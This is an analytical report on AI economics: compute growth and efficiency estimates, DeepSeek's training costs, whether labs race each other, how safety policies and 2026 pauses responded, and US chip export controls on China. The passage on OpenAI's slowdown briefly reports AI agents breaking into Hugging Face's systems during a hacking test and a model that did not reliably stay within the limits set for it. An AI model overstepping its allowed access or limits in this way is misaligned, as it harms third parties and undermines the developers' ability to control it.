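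The 5,000-fold increase is much larger than the industry trend of fivefold growth a year, which would give an increase of about 50-fold over the same period. Mertens and colleagues' top model for the first year was Meta's Llama 2, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4, so their data seem to start well below the frontier. With a 50-fold increase in compute and the same gain in efficiency, compute would still supply about two thirds of the growth in effective compute, instead of four fifths.

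Two other estimates are at opposite ends of the range. The low one, from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. The high one, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is based on the least compute that any developer had needed to reach a given score. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work back from METR's time horizons.

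| Estimate | Method | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Same data and model size | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extended to the scale of 2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Formula fitted to models from 2012 to 2023 | about 3× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Formula fitted to 809 newer models | about 3.4× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth in task length, minus the part due to compute | 3.5× (1.9× to 37×) |
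| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, including the later stages of training | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Cheapest models to reach an existing level | 16× to 60× |

The estimates partly measure different things. MIRI's figure describes how quickly the cost of catching up falls, and a developer that is catching up can learn from existing models. Inventing a method that improves the best model is harder. Mertens and colleagues find the same contrast. In their data, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest test score fell 50-fold.

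Companies find better methods by running experiments, which cost money, so even a perfect division between compute and methods wouldn't separate the effect of money from the effect of ideas. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. If a lab spends $900 million on experiments and discovers how to get twice as much from a $100 million run, these studies credit the improvement to methods, even though with less money the lab might have found it later or not at all.

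### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost $5.576 million. The figure became famous a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons step by step before it answers. Many investors concluded that AI companies had been buying far too many chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

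DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Its cluster had 2,048 of these chips, so the work would have taken about 57 days. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at a further $294,000.

The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek's technical report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments from the figure, and it also leaves out staff, data and the purchase of the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. If the final run was 9.6% to 22.6% of the research computing behind V3, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, that computing cost $25 million to $58 million. This range is a guess, because DeepSeek may have spent its budget differently.

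Even the narrow figure of $5.6 million wasn't far from the existing trend. GPT-4's final run, finished by early 2023, cost about $80 million at rental prices. If each year methods improved threefold and chips delivered 1.49 times as much computing for the same money, matching GPT-4 after 21 months should have cost about $5.8 million. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat the trend, but by much less than comparing $5.6 million with a Western company's whole budget suggests.

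DeepSeek also had the advantage of following others. Denain and Wu explain that a later developer can skip many experiments because it knows what worked, or can train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. A low training bill therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone could have made the first such model cheaply. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and another Chinese company, Moonshot, of distilling Claude, but that accusation doesn't establish how DeepSeek made V3.

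V3 is good evidence that a capability becomes much cheaper soon after someone first pays for it, but it does little to show that more money no longer helps at the frontier. The four largest data-centre builders kept increasing their spending, raising capex by 66% in 2025. When the same chips can do more, a company may spend less on them, or it may buy more because each one is more useful.

### If investment fell

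Whitfill and colleagues have a simple model of what would happen if computing grew more slowly. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on training compute and on the efficiency of its methods, and researchers find better methods by using compute for experiments. Slower growth in compute therefore holds back progress twice. The model leads to

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + k) × growth in compute

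where

- growth is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so fivefold growth is ln 5 ≈ 1.61;
- γ is how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, estimated at 0.454;
- k is how strongly efficiency responds to compute for experiments, about 0.95 by an estimate for OpenAI.

The product γ × (1 + k) is about 0.89. If compute grows fivefold a year, the time horizon grows by a factor of e^(0.89 × 1.61), or about 4.2, each year. The table applies this calculation to three scenarios. Its last column shows how long the best model would need to progress from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take a month, which are about 21 times longer.

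| Scenario | Growth in compute per year | Time horizon doubles every | From one day to one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pace continues | 5× | 6 months | 2.1 years |
| Growth rate halves | 2.2× | 12 months | 4.3 years |
| Spending stays flat and only chips improve | 1.49× | 24 months | 8.6 years |

In the last row, companies spend as much as before but stop increasing their budgets, and progress slows to about a quarter of its former rate. This is the clearest sense in which recent progress has depended on growing investment, not just a high level of it.

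Whitfill and colleagues ran their forecast with OpenAI's reported computing plan as of September 2025, in which computing growth slows from about 2028. Under that plan, an AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time is forecast to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For a system that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. OpenAI's plans may well have changed since then, so the size of the delays matters more than the dates.

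The model may exaggerate the delays because it assumes that only compute limits research. Adding human researchers changes the result surprisingly little, though. Halving the growth of compute would then slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The evidence for γ comes from only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. There are also hints in it that extra compute helps less at larger scales, which would make the delays longer.

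*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) predicted a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing progress somewhat and companies partly making up for it by investing more in better methods. The disagreement is about whether researchers can find those methods without more chips for experiments.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes, without measuring it, that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress for models of the same capability. By the same rule, suddenly halving research compute, as opposed to growing it more slowly, would slow progress by 29%. The assumption is plausible, since a lab that had to cut its experiments would presumably drop the least promising ones first.

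In Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, investment is both a cause and a result of progress. More compute lets AI take over more tasks, which raises economic output and pays for more compute. In such a model, investment falls if people expect AI to automate less or if rapid construction becomes too expensive, and lower investment then slows progress further. Gundlach and colleagues object that GATE, like several other forecasts, assumes that efficiency keeps improving smoothly however much compute is available. If the best methods work well only at large scale, GATE understates how severe a slowdown would be.

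A real fall in investment would affect models slowly, just as a rise does. About 80% of the $518 billion of spending in an earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus was non-cancellable or due whether or not Anthropic used the computing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Much of that capacity would still arrive after investors lost interest. If other customers went bankrupt, rents for computing would probably fall, so the surviving labs could rent more of it for the same money.

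Losing access to new funding would hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue roughly covers its current costs, while OpenAI spends about twice its revenue. If OpenAI ran out of cash and couldn't raise more, it would have to cut its costs by about half, and research would be an obvious target because customers wouldn't notice right away.

### Limits that money can't quickly lift

Progress could also slow even if investors stayed enthusiastic. AI chips need a type of fast memory that only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make in large amounts, and a new memory plant takes years to build. Until new plants open, some of the extra spending goes to higher prices. If AI companies spend 50% more and a shortage makes each server 25% more expensive, they get only 20% more servers.

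Problems with electricity and permits can delay a data centre even when the chips are ready, as they have at Stargate's site in New Mexico. Citing The Economist, Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In June the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. That may reduce opposition from people worried about their electricity bills, but it doesn't speed up the delivery of transformers or the approval of permits.

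Training runs also can't keep growing faster than the supply of computing. Epoch estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year before November 2026, while the compute in the largest language-model runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At those rates, the largest run's share of the world's capacity would almost double each year. If that share started at 2%, it would reach 100% after six years. Long before then, either chip production would have to speed up or the runs would have to grow more slowly.

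AI systems that do research could make progress depend less on investment. Cunningham and colleagues calculate what it would take for progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute. Each improvement in a model would have to speed up research enough to produce a larger improvement in the next one. By their estimates, each additional point on the ECI would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

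Cunningham and colleagues think the real effect is smaller so far. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive when the best Claude models scored roughly 16 points higher than in early 2025. That comes to 9% a point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the engineers overestimated. The real effect may be rising, however. The share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

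Even an effect below 15% would increase what research money can buy. If the effect is 9% a point, a 10% increase in research effort first makes methods about 10% more efficient. The better models then add almost 6% to research effort, the next ones add about 3% more, and the total gain approaches 24%. Each dollar of research would achieve more than twice as much as it would without the feedback, but progress would still slow if spending stopped growing.

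AI systems that do research also need chips, both to run on and to test their ideas. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A lab whose AI does much of the research may therefore have more reason to buy computing than a lab that relies on people.

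## Whether firms spend because their rivals do

A company may want more computing power because its customers or researchers need it, and in a race it would also want more because its rivals had more. Spending totals can't separate these motives, but two court cases have made public some messages in which people who approved the spending gave their reasons.

### What founders and executives wrote

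OpenAI's founders worried about Google before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

OpenAI's $1 billion pledge was a response to rivals' spending. The founders had apparently considered announcing $100 million. Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't provide, but most of the money never arrived.

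OpenAI once raised its spending within a day of hearing about a rival's plans. On 11 December 2015, just before OpenAI was publicly announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on the new team. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to ignore other offers. For ten people, the raises would add only $1 million a year. Two months later, Musk told his co-founder Greg Brockman to offer new recruits more too, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

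The reasons for buying chips were more mixed. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever told Musk that hundreds of chips could now work on a single experiment, so the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. A lab without rivals would also have wanted a bigger cluster after that advance. But a month later Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible and then "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. Anthropic spent almost that much on computing in the first half of 2026.

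Some of this rivalry was about who would control AGI. In a 2017 email reprinted in Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*, Sutskever told Musk that they both feared Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". He then objected that Musk's plan for OpenAI could make Musk a dictator. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this is high enmity, both toward a rival and within OpenAI.

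Emails to Musk may exaggerate the rivalry. He was OpenAI's best-known donor and DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", so anyone who wanted his money had a reason to mention DeepMind. OpenAI also chose which messages to publish on its blog.

In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, and its draft terms listed ordinary commercial aims, such as attracting new developers to its cloud business. By 2019 its executives were also worried about Google, as they discussed in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange that became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had once dismissed the AI labs' game-playing programs as stunts. He changed his mind when Microsoft needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT, a Google language model. By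 then Google had had a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models. Scott wrote that he was now "very, very worried" and that Microsoft was several years behind. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied that the email explained why he wanted to go ahead, and copied in the head of finance. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month.

Scott's email is strong evidence that a rival's progress led to spending. But his examples were better search results and better automatic completion in Gmail, so he was worried about losing customers to Google, and the public parts of the email don't mention AGI. Much of the email is redacted, and the redacted parts may contain other reasons.

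Later statements are less specific. Altman said in 2024 that he didn't care whether OpenAI spent $500 million or $50 billion a year as long as it could pay its bills, because it was making AGI, according to Fortune (2024). He didn't mention a rival. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He added that Alphabet could find other uses for spare equipment, an argument that would make sense even for a company with no competitors.

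Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made a similar argument in September 2025, but his depends more on rivals. He said it would be very unfortunate to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but worse to be unprepared if superintelligence came early. Suppose that building too much wastes $200 billion and being late costs $1 trillion. Then building now pays if the chance of early superintelligence is above one in six, because a sixth of $1,000 billion equals five sixths of $200 billion. But being late would cost that much only if another company got there first, since without rivals it would mostly delay Meta's profits.

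### Looking for a reaction in the figures

The four largest data-centre builders have increased their spending at the same time. Each raised its capital expenditure by between 40% and 83% in 2024, and by between 56% and 84% in 2025. They could be reacting to one another, or they could all be seeing the same demand. Economists call the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem.

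An invented example shows why total spending doesn't tell us whether firms spend because their rivals do. Two similar companies each spend an amount d for their own reasons, plus a fraction b of whatever the other spends. If each spends x in total, then x = d + bx, so x = d/(1 − b). Each company spends 100 if d is 100 and b is 0, but also if d is 60 and b is 0.4. Doubling d doubles the spending in both cases, so even years of data on the companies' joint growth wouldn't reveal b.

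A setback that hits only one company would show whether firms spend because their rivals do. Suppose company A loses a tax break and, for that reason alone, wants to spend 10 less.

| | Both before | A afterwards | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction (b = 0) | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Reaction (b = 0.4) | 100 | 88 | 95 |

B has lost nothing, so it cuts its spending only if it reacts to A. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen used a similar idea in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), a study of American companies' research spending. They used changes in tax credits, which had made research cheaper for some companies than for others, to help separate the effects of rivals' research from those of shared conditions.

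AI companies are harder to study this way because they are few and buy from the same suppliers. If one company cancels an order for scarce chips, a rival may buy them and spend more, which would hide any reaction to the first company's cut. A shock to one lab's funding would be easier to interpret. FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 took away one of Anthropic's largest investors, but ChatGPT's release the same month would have obscured any effect on other labs.

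Changes in the lead are another test. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long, and that models anyone can download are only about four months behind. Harris and Vickers' models of races predict the most effort when competitors are this close, and spending has reached a record. But the lead also changes often in markets that few people would call a dangerous race, such as smartphones.

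A better study would compare companies' spending plans just before and after a rival took the lead. It would track new contracts and revised plans, which have exact dates, because capex responds too slowly. The sample would still be small, since four companies reporting every quarter for three years give only 48 observations, many of them correlated. Until someone does such a study well, the evidence that companies react to each other's spending consists mostly of documents and individual decisions.

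The pace of releases is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, seven weeks later. A company could release models this quickly because of its rivals or because its customers are impatient. To tell whether companies release models earlier in response to a rival's release, researchers would need to know when each model was ready, and companies rarely publish that date.

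### Demand, cheap capital and imitation

Each rival explanation makes at least one prediction that can be compared with what happened.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Race | A company spends more after a rival gets ahead, even if its own sales haven't changed | Microsoft in 2019 and Meta in 2025 fit fairly well |
| Demand | Spending follows a company's own orders | Anthropic fits, Meta doesn't |
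| Cheap capital | Spending falls when borrowing becomes expensive | Spending on large models rose after interest rates did |
| Imitation among investors | Investors follow each other and ignore results | Anthropic's expected valuation fell when its growth slowed |

Demand explains much of Anthropic's spending. Its revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, while it was paying high prices for short-term computing. Demand has looked less secure at times. When Anthropic first filed to list its shares, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. One of Anthropic's early investors also told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. Anthropic still signed or enlarged several computing contracts with SpaceX between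 May and October, but its sales kept growing too, so the complaints don't show that it was buying ahead of demand just to beat a rival.

Price cuts are mixed evidence of competition. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July and that Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Companies with more customers than they can serve don't usually lower prices, so these cuts suggest strong competition. But serving a model of a given quality also becomes cheaper every year, and a company can pass on part of the saving even when demand exceeds its capacity.

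The explanations also overlap, because a rival's progress affects demand for a company's own products. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so a company whose newest model disappoints can lose customers very quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks this happened to Anthropic in the third quarter, when users disliked some of its models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. A study that held each company's sales constant would therefore underestimate the rivalry.

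Having one of the best models is also very profitable. On the developer platform Vercel, open models processed more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of customers' spending. A company that hopes to earn that premium has a reason to keep up with the best models even if it never expects AGI.

SpaceX's conduct is hard to reconcile with a race in which only the winner matters. It owns xAI, yet it rents computing to Anthropic, a competitor. Musk, who was so afraid of losing to DeepMind in 2016, now helps a rival train better models. He may have more chips than xAI can use well, or xAI may be too far behind to catch up even with them. In either case, SpaceX valued the rent more than any advantage it would have gained by keeping the chips from Anthropic.

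Cheap capital can explain how some companies paid for their growth, but not when they grew. Investors copying one another probably contributed to the heavy demand for Anthropic's shares, but investors also paid attention to results. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic's expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October as the company's growth slowed.

AI companies may also compete for investors. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that some analysts thought whichever of Anthropic and OpenAI listed first could gain a decisive advantage, because investors might not want to buy enough shares to support two such large listings. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) advised readers not to make too much of the order, since Wall Street knew both companies well. OpenAI seems to have agreed, as Altman called a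 listing in 2026 "ill-advised" and the company decided to wait and see how investors treated Anthropic.

The evidence fits a contest for customers better than a contest for one final prize. Rivals' progress clearly influences how much a company spends, but much of that influence comes from the effect on its sales. Fear that somebody else will build AGI influences spending most at Meta and at companies with little revenue to justify their spending, such as OpenAI in its first years.

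### Whether speed has cost safety

A contest for customers can still be dangerous if companies take less care in order to win. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model for dangerous abilities, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper linked the haste to pressure from competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That is plausible, but automation doesn't help outside testers who need time to find problems nobody expected.

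Companies have also made their safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. An October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy contained a similar exception in a footnote.

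Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed a commitment to stop if it couldn't make its models adequately safe, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article. Anthropic instead promised a list of ambitious but nonbinding safety goals, regular reports on risk and, in some cases, reviews by outside experts. It also described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

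(Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. That round probably accounts for most of the $42 billion or so that its May round left unexplained, and it raises the 2026 total for stand-alone AGI companies from $322 billion to about $352 billion.)

Memorandum, another newsletter, reports that Anthropic would now pause only if it led the field and the risk of a catastrophe was material. This is close to the public-information case in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Armstrong and colleagues derived that result by assuming that each team chooses the best strategy for itself. Anthropic's written policy now includes a similar condition, which is a clear sign that rivals can affect how careful a lab is.

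Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change to TIME, saying that promises to act alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*). If a careful company stops and a less careful one continues, the world may be no safer.

A hypothetical example shows when he would be right. Companies A and B are equally likely to build the first very powerful AI. A thinks its own AI would have a 90% chance of being safe and B's a 70% chance, so the overall chance of a safe outcome is 80%. Pausing would raise the chance that A's AI is safe to 95%, but reduce A's chance of being first to 30%. The overall chance of a safe outcome would then fall to 77.5% (0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70%), so A should carry on.

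This reasoning has two weaknesses. B may believe it is the safer company, in which case neither will ever pause. The calculation also assumes that B ignores what A does. If A's pause raised B's safety from 70% to 74%, by embarrassing B or persuading a government to act, the overall chance would be 80.3% and A should pause after all. So a small reaction by others could reverse Kaplan's conclusion, but nobody knows how large that reaction would be.

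Critics also see a longer retreat by Anthropic. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of a post from the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only second-best models. Claude 3 Opus and later models then advanced the frontier. Anthropic's founders have long argued that safety research needs advanced models, so they may have given that impression without making a firm promise. In 2026 the company said that "you can't do safety from second place". If it believes this, it will treat keeping up with its rivals as part of its safety work.

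### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month it began withholding its most powerful model. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that the company had withheld Mythos from general release between February and June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Racing to the Precipice* predicts this too, because a leader can give up some of its lead for safety and still be ahead. The delay is less consistent with a race in which every company must release its models as soon as it can.

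OpenAI slowed down after its systems caused harm. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported a broader pause in September. Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

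Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only days before that report, so OpenAI gave up a release when a racing company would have badly wanted one. This is good evidence that competition doesn't override every safety concern. But after a public accident, a company also has to think about lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers. OpenAI's decision would be stronger evidence if nobody outside the company had known about the danger.

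Several companies also said they wanted everyone to slow down. In June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, according to *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026). Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) says the proposal depended on agreement from Anthropic's global peers and on some means of enforcement. In September Amodei asked the industry to improve its models more slowly in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Employees of the leading labs wrote an open letter on the same theme.

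This agreement fits the idea of a race fairly well. A company that wanted to slow down but feared losing its place would ask for a rule that also bound its rivals, while one that just enjoyed building AI quickly would have no reason to ask for a limit. However, the statements were easy to make, because none of these executives had to slow down until the others did.

Anthropic's prospectus is more informative than its essays because misleading investors can have legal consequences. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Its main plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails, which is close to saying that it must go faster because its rivals will.

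Anthropic also acknowledged in its prospectus that its safety measures could let less cautious competitors improve their models faster, Yeni Şafak reports. It warned that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News (*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). David Hsu, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that safety might not keep up (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

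Companies list almost any risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning is weak evidence of how likely they think the event is. Still, Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250.

The prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had postponed training a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on how developers build it, and partly on whether they are willing or required to hold a model back. He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

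If a typical lead is about four months, a six-week delay is roughly a third of it. That is a serious setback for a company that thezvi believes had recently fallen behind on quality. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company in that position would take less care. But Anthropic kept releasing finished products throughout the autumn, so the delay has weakened its future position while hardly reducing its current sales.

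Tech Trenches, whose author is a persistent critic of Anthropic, objects that outsiders can't verify any of this. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its precautions are good enough. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which the 14-day rule exempts. The author still believes the delay is real, because a false claim in a prospectus would be risky. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

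Other critics doubt the motive. Trent argues that a slower frontier would protect Anthropic's position, and Fudan University (2026) notes that outside observers linked the call for a pause in June to Anthropic's plans for a listing. Both suspicions are reasonable, but warning about human extinction is an unusual way to attract investors, and a rule can be good even if its supporters want to profit from it.

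Amodei has answered by listing decisions that lost Anthropic money or influence: the delay to Mythos, strict filters on biological questions, a clash with the American defence department and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* compares these with complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin about the $500 billion of computing deals, the heavy spending on AI that improves AI, and the removal of the promise to pause. Amodei called the computing deals and research spending ordinary. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's choices involved sacrifices, although he thinks other considerations forced some of them.

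Both lists can be accurate. Anthropic has accepted losses for the sake of caution when it could bear them, and it has kept buying computing power on a scale that only makes sense if it intends to stay at the front. Amodei wants Congress to remove the conflict by making every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A mandatory wait would at least stop one American lab from gaining on another by skipping it, but it would not bind DeepSeek or other developers in China.

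## Whether countries are in a race

A mandatory wait for American labs makes less sense if a Chinese lab would use the time to overtake them. This objection assumes that China wants to build AGI first and that it could. Hogarth doubted both in 2023 because he thought the Chinese Communist Party was unlikely to let a company build something more powerful than Xi Jinping, and that American limits on chip sales would stop China from racing ahead of DeepMind or OpenAI.

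### Comparing the money

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives totals for private investment in all AI companies, not just those that aim at AGI.

| Private AI investment | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | $20.9bn |
| Growth since 2024 | 160% | 32% | 7% |
| Generative AI only, 2025 | $163.6bn | $1.5bn | $3.2bn |

American companies raised 23 times as much money as Chinese ones in 2025. In the same data, they raised only about four times as much from 2013 to 2024.

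These totals don't reliably show how close a region's companies are to the frontier. European companies raised two thirds more than Chinese ones, but China has several developers near the frontier and Europe has at most one, Mistral.

Totals of private investment miss much of China's effort. DeepSeek probably added nothing to the 2025 figure, because it grew out of its founder's hedge fund and didn't close its first round of outside funding until the summer of 2026. The totals also leave out government guidance funds, state investment funds meant to earn a return and serve official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

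Adding China's government guidance funds to its private investment would close most of the gap with the United States up to 2023. Private investors put about $362 billion into American AI companies from 2013 to 2023 and $110 billion into Chinese ones. With the guidance funds, China's total rises to $294 billion, or four fifths of the American figure. This somewhat overstates China's position, since the funds' total covers 13 more years and may include deals that the private data also count. The funds make much less difference after 2023. American AI companies raised almost $400 billion privately in 2024 and 2025, more than twice what the funds had put into AI in 24 years.

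In March 2025 China announced another state fund for AI and other advanced technologies. Officials expected to raise $138 billion over 20 years, or about $7 billion a year, and only part of that money is for AI.

The gap between the United States and China is smaller in capital expenditure than in private investment. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The Financial Times put ByteDance's capital expenditure for 2025 at about $21 billion, and Tencent spent about $11 billion in 2024. Together the three companies' figures come to roughly $50 billion a year, about an eighth of the $416 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent in 2025. The comparison is rough because the years differ, and it omits Baidu, Huawei and China's state telecom companies.

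Dollar figures also don't account for price differences between countries. A hypothetical Chinese lab spends $300 million on staff and electricity and $700 million on computing. If staff and electricity cost half as much as in the United States, they would cost $600 million at American prices. If export controls mean that the lab gets only 60% as much computing for its money, that computing is worth $420 million. The total is $1.02 billion, so the two corrections almost cancel out. They wouldn't cancel out for a lab that spent nearly everything on chips, and the largest labs' budgets have been moving in that direction.

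Chinese developers have started to raise money on the stock market, though not much by American standards. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic took in 100 times their combined total in November.

DeepSeek's second round is much larger. In October 2026 the company was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan ($12 billion), according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least US$12 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. That is about as much as private investors put into all Chinese AI companies in 2025. The Express Tribune's *DeepSeek set to net over $12b in new fundraising, source says* (2026) reports a similar figure from a Reuters source. DeepSeek had asked for 50 billion yuan, so Chinese investors were evidently willing to back a leading lab on a large scale. Tencent and the battery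 maker CATL promised some of the largest sums.

DeepSeek is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia for at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips. Even if each chip matched an Nvidia H100, 160,000 of them would have only about 3% of the computing power that Epoch AI projects for Stargate's New Mexico site by the end of 2028.

### Chip controls and state programmes

The United States began restricting China's supply of AI chips six months before Hogarth's essay, and has since changed the rules many times.

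| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars sales to China of the best AI chips and of advanced chip-making equipment |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to the H800, which Nvidia had designed for China, and to chips sent abroad for Chinese companies |
| January 2025 | Publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most countries |
| April to August 2025 | Blocks the weaker H20, then allows it in return for a share of the revenue; also drops the Diffusion Rule |
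| December 2025 | Agrees to license the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricts renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad |

The latest change closes a gap in the earlier rules. As The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips but seemed free to rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. The Commerce Department now says that its 2023 rule had always covered such rentals, which surprised lawyers and data-centre owners.

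An interim final rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions.

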